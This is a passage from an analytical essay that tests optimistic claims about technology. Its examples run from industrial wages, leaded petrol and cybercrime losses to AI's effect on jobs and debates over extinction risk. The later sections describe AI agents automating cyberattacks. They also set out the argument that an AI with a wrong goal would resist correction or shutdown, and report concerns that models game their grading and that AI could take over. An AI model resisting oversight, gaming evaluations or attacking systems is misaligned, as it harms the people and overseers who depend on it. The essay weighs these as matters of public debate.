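Workers did not get much money in exchange at first. The economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while real wages, which are adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so workers eventually caught up, but many people born in Manchester in 1800 did not live to see the improvement.

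Some workers became much poorer. Weavers who worked at home on hand looms earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 but only about 6 in the 1830s, a much larger fall than the fall in prices. Many of the people harmed most by the production of cheap cotton cloth lived far from Manchester. Newitz mentions Eli Whitney, whose cotton gin of 1793 separated cotton fibres from seeds so quickly that planters in the American South could make a fortune from cotton. Although the gin saved labour, it helped to expand slavery, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

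Industry did not cause all the hardship in Britain. War and bad harvests also held wages down, and other historians think wages rose faster than Allen believes. The population of Great Britain doubled between 1801 and 1851, and without industry this larger population might have been even poorer. Many families chose to move to the cities for better pay, though their children had no say in the decision.

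Life expectancy in Britain is now about 81, twice the national figure of 1840, which supports Kurzweil's claim that life gets better over the long run. But the gains also depended on government. Councils built sewers and piped in clean water, and Parliament restricted child labour. Coal smoke was still a danger more than a century after Engels's visit. A London smog killed thousands of people in 1952, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later.

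Some of these harms were also probably imaginable at the time. Newitz writes that industry destroys life in ways Adam Smith could not have imagined, but Smith warned in 1776 that a man who spent his life repeating a few simple operations would lose the habit of thinking. In 1784 the physician Thomas Percival and his colleagues investigated a fever at a cotton mill near Manchester and called for shorter hours for the children who worked there. Climate change fits Newitz's description better, because nobody calculated how much carbon dioxide could warm the planet until the 1890s, when Britain had been burning coal in factories for more than a century.

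### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The American engineer Thomas Midgley was responsible for two of the most harmful products of the twentieth century, leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies sold leaded gasoline for decades despite clear warnings. The harm from CFCs was a surprise, but governments acted on it fairly quickly.

In 1921 Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that it could seriously threaten public health. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 after the compound made them delirious. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead from exhaust would poison people so gradually that the public would not notice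 until it was too late.

The companies briefly stopped selling the fuel while a government committee investigated. After a short study of drivers and garage workers, the committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research. Industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. The United States started to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the fuel had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by an average of 2.6 points. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume study of warnings that governments ignored, has a chapter on the case.

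Midgley's other invention was the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators. In 1928 he found that they could safely replace the earlier gases, which could poison people or catch fire. Nobody had reason to think that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They later strengthened the treaty and eliminated almost all production. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

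The ozone treaty came 13 years after the warning, whereas the American ban on leaded petrol came 74 years after. Better evidence of the harm to the ozone layer explains some of the difference. The ozone hole was easy to show on a map, but a parent can't see that a child has lost two or three IQ points to lead. Independent scientists studied the ozone layer, while the lead industry dominated research on its own product.

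Commercial interests probably mattered as well. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. Oil companies could have added alcohol to petrol instead of lead, but anyone could make alcohol, and General Motors had patents on the lead additive. American companies gained a strong commercial reason to sell unleaded petrol in the 1970s, when carmakers began to fit catalytic converters, because leaded petrol ruins them. Chemists had found alternatives in both cases, but an alternative helps much more if powerful companies can profit from it.

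Two cases can't prove this, but it fits the wider pattern in the European Environment Agency's studies. The agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely. Its *Science for precautionary decision‑making* repeats an earlier conclusion that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Antibiotic resistance is a current example. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan for it, but The Straits Times reports that only 42 fund, use and check theirs.

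The companies that sold leaded petrol had heard the warnings about its danger, but they had a profitable product to defend. This is a problem for Newitz's explanation, because it supports money better than religious longing as the cause of one-sidedness.

### Ignored warnings and false alarms

The first volume of *Late Lessons*, published in 2001, had 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The Nature Institute counts 20 in the second, published in 2013. Most of the case studies are about hazards that people warned of and governments neglected. Asbestos is a typical example. The first credible warning came in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999.

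Doctors recognized the harm of large doses of radiation long before they recognized the harm of smaller ones. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, Mazur (1996) describes how Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally died after repeated exposure to X-rays. Doctors concluded from such cases that radiation was safe in doses too small to burn the skin. In 1944, doctors used X-rays to shrink the young Mazur's tonsils. Thousands of children had this treatment, which was later found to cause thyroid cancer.

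Cases like these prove that governments have ignored good warnings, but because they were chosen by their outcome, they don't show how often warnings are good. Suppose people raise 100 alarms, of which 30 are true, and governments ignore them all. A historian who starts with the 30 disasters will find that somebody warned of every one. The other 70 alarms left no disaster to investigate, so the historian may never discover that most of the warnings were wrong, and may judge caution to have been wiser than it was.

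The agency knew about this gap. For the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they could use. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases where a government had regulated something and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from critics of regulation, and sorted them as follows:

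| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was inconclusive | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| The government never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
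| The government acted on a false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four confirmed false alarms concerned technologies, and two concerned natural threats. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, through a process that doesn't seem to occur in people. They also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. The natural threats were a maize disease and the swine flu of 1976. The US government vaccinated 40 million people against the flu, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, 107 cases of a rare nerve disease had been reported, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among everyone else. The harm in that case came from using a technology as a precaution rather than from holding one back.

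The result is strong evidence against the critics who compiled the original lists, because they were looking for false alarms and more than a quarter of the risks they chose were real. It is much weaker evidence that governments rarely overreact. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, but nobody had counted all the warnings or all the regulations. They had one list of alleged false alarms and another of known disasters, and the lengths of two such lists are weak evidence of how common either mistake is.

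The count also depends on the 32 inconclusive cases. Of the 32 alarms that turned out clearly real or clearly false, four were false, or one in eight. If every inconclusive risk proved harmless, and governments had acted on all of them, the share of false alarms would be 36 out of 64, or more than half.

Others have questioned the verdicts themselves. Hansen and Tickner drew on an earlier analysis of the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the three researchers had labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin's feared risks were real. They also listed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk,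 although American food regulators consider it generally safe.

A fairer sample would include warnings regardless of whether they proved correct. Mazur came closer to this in a later book, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had selected because they were controversial, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were more likely to be true, but the amount of publicity made no difference. His sample still leaves out harms that nobody warned about and warnings that never reached the newspapers.

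The outcome of a decision doesn't always show whether the decision was good. Mazur points out that American health officials promoted fluoride in drinking water by 1951, before they had finished the ten-year trial meant to test it. By the 1990s the case for its safety was much stronger, but he still thought the decision had been reckless. The flu vaccination of 1976 did more harm than good, although many experts had sensible reasons to expect an epidemic.

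The same distinction applies to advocates who use past progress to dismiss present warnings. Industry and antibiotics brought gains far larger than the harms, and rejecting them outright would have been a terrible mistake, but that does not vindicate those who ignored the dangers. The long-term improvement that Kurzweil celebrates is partly the work of people who complained about technology. Cities became healthier because people who saw the damage demanded sewers and clean water, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments acted on a warning.

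## Have the advocates' reassurances about AI held up so far?

Advocates of the singularity have promised that defences will keep pace with attacks, that new jobs will replace those lost to machines, and that almost everyone will share the gains. More than a billion people now use AI. Statistics from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check on these promises, though the evidence on jobs and incomes covers only a few years.

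### Kurzweil's figure for computer viruses

When Kurzweil replied to Joy in 2000, he used computer viruses as a test case. People had feared that malicious software would destroy the networks it infected, but he thought the defences had been "largely effective". He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and communication links. He also said that people were fairly relaxed about computer viruses because they rarely killed anyone, and that the response to a deadly replicator would be far more intense.

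He gave no source for his figure, and it may have been too low even then. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2019) estimated that the digital economy was 5.9% of American output in 1997. At that share, it was worth about $600 billion in 2000, and a tenth of 1% of that is $600 million. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world by email, and consultants put the damage at several billion dollars. Such estimates were little better than guesses, but the damage in the US alone could easily have exceeded $600 million.

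The latest official figure for the digital economy is $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10.0% of US output, according to BEA's *Digital Economy*. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $20.877 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025. That is 0.8% of the 2022 digital economy, or eight times Kurzweil's ceiling. The comparison is a little unfair because the losses are from three years later than the digital economy figure. With the FBI's 2022 total of $10.3 billion, the ratio is 0.4%. If the digital economy was still a tenth of output in 2025, the ratio for that year is about 0.7%.

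Kurzweil was writing about malicious software, however, and most of the FBI's total comes from fraud. Investment scams alone cost $8.6 billion. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) reports only $32.3 million of losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That is about 0.001% of the digital economy, so on this reading Kurzweil was right by a wide margin.

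The ransomware figure is far too low, though. Security Point Break (2026) notes the FBI's warning that many victims leave downtime, lost business and repairs out of the losses they report. In 2024 a single ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes American medical bills, cost its owner about $3 billion. That is more than 90 times the FBI's ransomware figure for all of 2025, and slightly more than a tenth of 1% of the digital economy.

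Many victims of other cybercrimes never report them. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this and estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is seven times the FBI's total, but the correction is uncertain because nobody knows how many crimes go unreported.

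The benefit is even harder to measure than the losses. BEA's figure covers items such as hardware, software, online sales and paid digital services. It leaves out most of the value of free services and much of what hospitals and banks gain from their computers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) that AI chatbots are worth $172 billion a year to their American users, beyond what they pay. That is about twelve times what consumers worldwide were expected to spend on such tools in 2025. If the whole digital economy were worth twelve times its official size, the benefit would be about $31 trillion.

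| Losses counted | Amount | Share of $2.6 trillion | Share of $31 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported ransomware | $32 million | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Reported ransomware and data breaches | $1.8 billion | 0.07% | 0.006% |
| All reported cybercrime | $20.9 billion | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| All cybercrime, including an estimate for unreported crimes | $148.2 billion | 5.7% | 0.5% |

The larger benefit is only an illustration, because chatbots are an extreme case of a product people use without paying. The official figure could also be too high, since without computers the same workers and money would have produced something else. Some of the fraud would still have happened without computers.

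Kurzweil's figure is therefore defensible if the damage is defined narrowly or the benefit generously, but it does not hold under the most straightforward use of the official statistics. His larger point still holds, because even if the damage from cybercrime equals 5.7% of the benefit of computers, the benefit is more than seventeen times the damage.

The trend in losses is a better test of whether defences are keeping pace, because a technology can be well worth having even while its defences fall behind. CyberScoop reports that losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. The output of the digital economy grew by an average of 6.3% a year after inflation between 2017 and 2022, according to BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023). Inflation and better reporting explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Some defences do work. An FBI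 team that tries to freeze stolen money saved $679 million in 2025, which was 58% of the amount at stake in its cases but only about 3% of the year's reported losses.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

These figures mostly predate the latest hacking tools. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about software that lets AI agents break into computer systems with little human help. Security specialists originally designed such tools to test their own defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Compared with hackers who lack these tools, the agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly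 used in an October hack of the European Commission.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate had risen about fivefold. The regulator received 1,256 reports in the entire previous fiscal year. These totals leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number is probably higher.

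They don't show how much of the increase AI caused. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, suggests that AI tools helped with many of the breaches but gives no count. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, each of which may file a report. Reports could therefore have grown fivefold even if attacks grew by less.

The FBI added its own warning on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that campaigns since at least October have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI's title is therefore not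 evidence that the singularity has arrived.

The NCSC's warning also contains the best evidence for Kurzweil's side. The centre wrote that none of the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting was new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that the defences already exist but many organizations haven't put them in place. However, the centre can only judge attacks that somebody has noticed. Martin reports that the present tools are easy to detect, but that future ones may not be.

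Successful attacks can also become more common even when defences remain just as effective. Suppose a company's precautions stop 99% of attempted break-ins. If cheap AI tools increase the attempts from 100 a year to 1,000, the successful ones rise from one to ten.

Defenders have AI too, and on 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne still expected a rise in incidents, possibly an unprecedented one, because attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for years.

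The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can't use AI as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital can't let one experiment on the systems its patients depend on. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

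The centre's reassurance about old weaknesses may not hold either. A week after its November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

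The reassurance that defences keep pace did not hold up in the autumn of 2026. Kurzweil was right that people respond more intensely as a threat grows, since Japan's government promised emergency measures at the end of October. By then, however, companies had reported leaks covering about 260 million people, many of them counted more than once. It is too early to say how long the attackers' advantage will last. Defenders may eventually gain the advantage if old software contains a limited number of flaws and they can fix most of them, but the flaws may not run out if AI helps people write new software faster than anyone can check it.

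### New jobs for old

Kurzweil bases his reassurance about work on what happened to jobs in the twentieth century. In an interview for *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017), he imagined telling Americans in 1900 that the share of them working on farms would fall from 38% to 2% by 2015, and the share in factories from 25% to 9%. They would have been horrified. He would have replied that new jobs "at the top of the skill ladder" would more than replace the lost ones, but he could not have described them because nobody had invented them yet.

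Altman is more guarded. He has called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer", but *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment". He also complained that almost every company that lays people off now blames AI, whether or not AI is the reason.

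If an adjustment has begun, it should appear first among young people, because companies can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. Research from the United States, France and Canada in 2026 found mixed results.

In August, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do, was 19% lower than that of their peers. Their paper from a year earlier, which used records from the payroll company ADP, put the relative decline at 13%, so the gap appears to be growing.

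A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Suppose 100 young people have exposed jobs and 100 have other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups are now 90 and 110, so employment is 18% lower in exposed jobs than in other jobs, although nobody is unemployed. The ten could still have lower pay or worse prospects in their new jobs.

In *Generative AI*, published in October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. This could be because employers are keeping their existing workers and hiring fewer new ones. If so, statistics on total employment would miss much of the early harm, because the people affected were never hired.

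Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. For example, if hiring had fallen by 20% in exposed jobs and 15% in other jobs, comparing the two would suggest that AI caused only the extra five percentage points.

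The American and French comparisons control for a general slowdown of this kind, but they can't rule out every other cause. In 2022, interest rates rose sharply, technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back, and ChatGPT was released in November. Software developers were unusually vulnerable to all three changes, so it is hard to attribute a fall in their hiring to any one of them.

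On balance, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not caused a general loss of jobs. This is roughly what Altman predicted, but it neither confirms nor refutes Kurzweil's prediction, which could take decades to test. AI has also not taken over much work yet. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical user said AI supported about 10% of their work.

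The findings raise a difficulty for Kurzweil's image of a ladder. People usually reach the top of a profession by starting at the bottom, and a junior lawyer learns the trade partly by doing the routine work that AI now does well. If employers stop hiring beginners, fewer people will have the experience that the new jobs at the top require. A good test will be whether people who were 22 in 2026 have caught up with earlier generations by age 30.

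### Mathematical proofs and other benefits

Some of the benefits advocates promised have arrived, most clearly in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. He guided the approach, but by his own account Claude was far ahead of him by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day and recorded the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

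AI also solved other famous problems that month. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP is not equal to VNP, which means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain quantities. The problem, an algebraic relative of the best-known open problem in computer science, had been open since the late 1970s. Earlier in November the startup Physical Superintelligence had used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

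These results undermine critics who treat the benefits as a fantasy. Anyone can read the proofs for free, though few people can follow them. The results are weaker evidence for the reassurances about harm, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can certify that a new policy will help people who lose their jobs. The techniques may be more useful for security, since programmers can use proof checkers to show that software is free of particular kinds of flaw. If AI makes such proofs practical for ordinary software, they could become one of the defences Kurzweil hoped for.

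### Who gets the gains

Kurzweil's answer to Lanier, that new technologies soon become almost free, has held up well for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

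Low prices have helped AI to spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that 115 million Americans aged 18 to 64 use it, or 56% of that age group. To find out what AI was worth to users, they asked 1,908 of them in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that gives the total of $172 billion a year.

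The typical user gains much less than the average. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11.40, and if every user valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. The 12% of users who refused even $500 account for roughly half of the estimated value, because they add $60 to the average per user (12% of $500). Their true valuation could be much higher, since the researchers capped it at $500.

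The gains do not go only to the rich. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, and that a college degree made no significant difference. People who used AI regularly or at work valued it most. This is good evidence for the advocates. However, the researchers acknowledge that people may respond differently to a hypothetical question than to a real offer, and that the estimate leaves out side effects such as addiction and lost expertise. The Decoder notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

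More recently, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total value at $183 billion in July 2026. The results suggest that the increase since March came from new users, while the value per person fell slightly.

Workers' share of income is less reassuring. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. The rest of the income includes profits, rent, interest and the earnings of the self-employed.

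AI alone can't explain this fall. The workers' share of income has drifted down since about 1970, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, among other causes. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If total income rises from $100 to $110 while the workers' share slips from 50% to 49.6%, their pay still rises by about 9%. The figure also leaves out what workers gain from using free or cheap AI tools, since that doesn't count as pay.

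The reassurance has held up for access to AI, but not for income. Hundreds of millions of people can afford a capable chatbot, yet a growing share of the economy's income is going to the owners of companies and property. AI could make this worse if it replaces workers faster than it makes them more productive, but a few years of data aren't enough to tell whether it will. Altman thinks the danger is real. He told the conference in March that capitalism has depended on a balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people can't "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it.

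## Do warnings of human extinction answer the objection?

Many people who expect a singularity fear it. Some have warned for decades that superhuman machines could kill everyone, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined a call to slow AI development. It would be unreasonable to accuse these people of ignoring harm, so critics have revised the objection and now say they focus on one speculative harm and neglect the harms AI is already causing.

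### How some enthusiasts came to fear the singularity

Good's 1965 argument depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile enough to explain how to control it, and Vinge warned in 1993 that it might not be. Neither explained in much detail why a machine would harm people when nobody had designed it to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, did much of that work. He had helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it good goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to that problem. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, put their conclusion in the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

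*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning behind warnings of extinction. People find it hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever goal a machine has, it will do better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. A machine with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction. If it has also improved itself until it plans and persuades far better than people do, people will probably be unable to stop it, and it doesn't have to hate anyone for this to happen. But the conclusion depends on every step, and if machines improved themselves only slowly, people might have time to notice a wrong goal and fix it.

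The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed this danger among others in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which introduced the term. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25%.

Bostrom was also a leading transhumanist, and his definition of existential disaster reflects this by including a civilization that survives but can never develop advanced technology. He feared missing a good singularity as well as having a bad one, so he belongs among the advocates as much as among the people who warn.

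### The warnings of 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in January called *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", but he disliked the exaggerated language of "doomerism". The essay covers five kinds of risk. AI systems might pursue goals of their own, small groups might use them to make biological or cyber weapons, powerful people might use them to seize control, AI could disrupt the economy, and it could have indirect effects that are hard to foresee.

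The alarm became front-page news in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that on 12 September he published an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one.

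At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are therefore learning to game the grading.

Samrat X and Sharma see a broad consensus that superintelligent AI may escape human control. That is fair if "may" covers small probabilities, but the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is well below Hubinger's. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all worked at the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

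The charge of leaving harm out fails against all these people. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states in its title a complaint that fits some of them better. Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building such machines, as his beliefs seem to require, while Amodei and Altman run companies that build them. Amodei and Altman would answer that someone less careful would otherwise build them first. That answer depends on their being more careful, which Coxon denied after working for both companies.

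### The revised charge

The idea that fear of the singularity is a distraction predates today's chatbots. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, the roboticist Winfield (2014) asked readers to imagine someone listing all the nightmares that might follow from faster-than-light travel. That person might end up wanting to stop the research and forget about climate change, although nobody has any idea how to travel that fast. Winfield thought people who worried about the singularity were making the same mistake.

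The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the argument several times. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that such alarm calls "distract us from a more pressing problem". In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which Philosophy Break quotes, he said he was not worried about superintelligent agents enslaving humanity, but saw less dramatic and much more likely scenarios that called for immediate action. His main fear, as WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* explains, was that people would come to rely too much on machines that do not understand what they are doing.

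Dennett later became more alarmed. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), he warned that AI "could signal the end of human civilisation". In his last years he worried particularly about "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human and so destroy the trust that a society needs. He became similarly alarmed to Yudkowsky by thinking about a nearer harm, without adopting Yudkowsky's view.

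In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack on seven overlapping movements that they named TESCREAL, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page run by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind the effort to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that people who hold these values build systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". On this view, optimists and people who warn of extinction belong to the same group of movements and neglect the same victims.

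Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It does explain why some people, such as Bostrom, appear among both the hopeful and the fearful. But a history of disreputable associations can't show whether a machine would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres also end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety tests, instead of trying to build an all-knowing system. Many of the people they criticize could agree with this recommendation, since if everyone followed it, no one would build the machine Yudkowsky fears.

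James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, gave the fullest recent version in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" and describes an "abandoned present" in which handheld devices time the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and people in poor countries suffer trauma from viewing violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He also points out that Musk, who warns of an AI apocalypse, runs an AI company that pollutes the air of a largely Black, working-class neighbourhood in Memphis.

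The September warnings revived the argument. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid the known harms, and found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball blames the AI industry for setting the terms of debate and says the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not the probabilities.

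These critics mix claims that can be true or false separately. They say that attention is limited, so worry about extinction leaves less for everything else, and that the warnings serve the companies. Many also say that the danger is unreal. But someone could accept that attention is limited and conclude that extinction deserves most of it, and the warnings could be correct even if they help the companies.

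### Do extinction stories reduce other worries?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test the claim about attention on members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

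Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

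If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. The average differences were:

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
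| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

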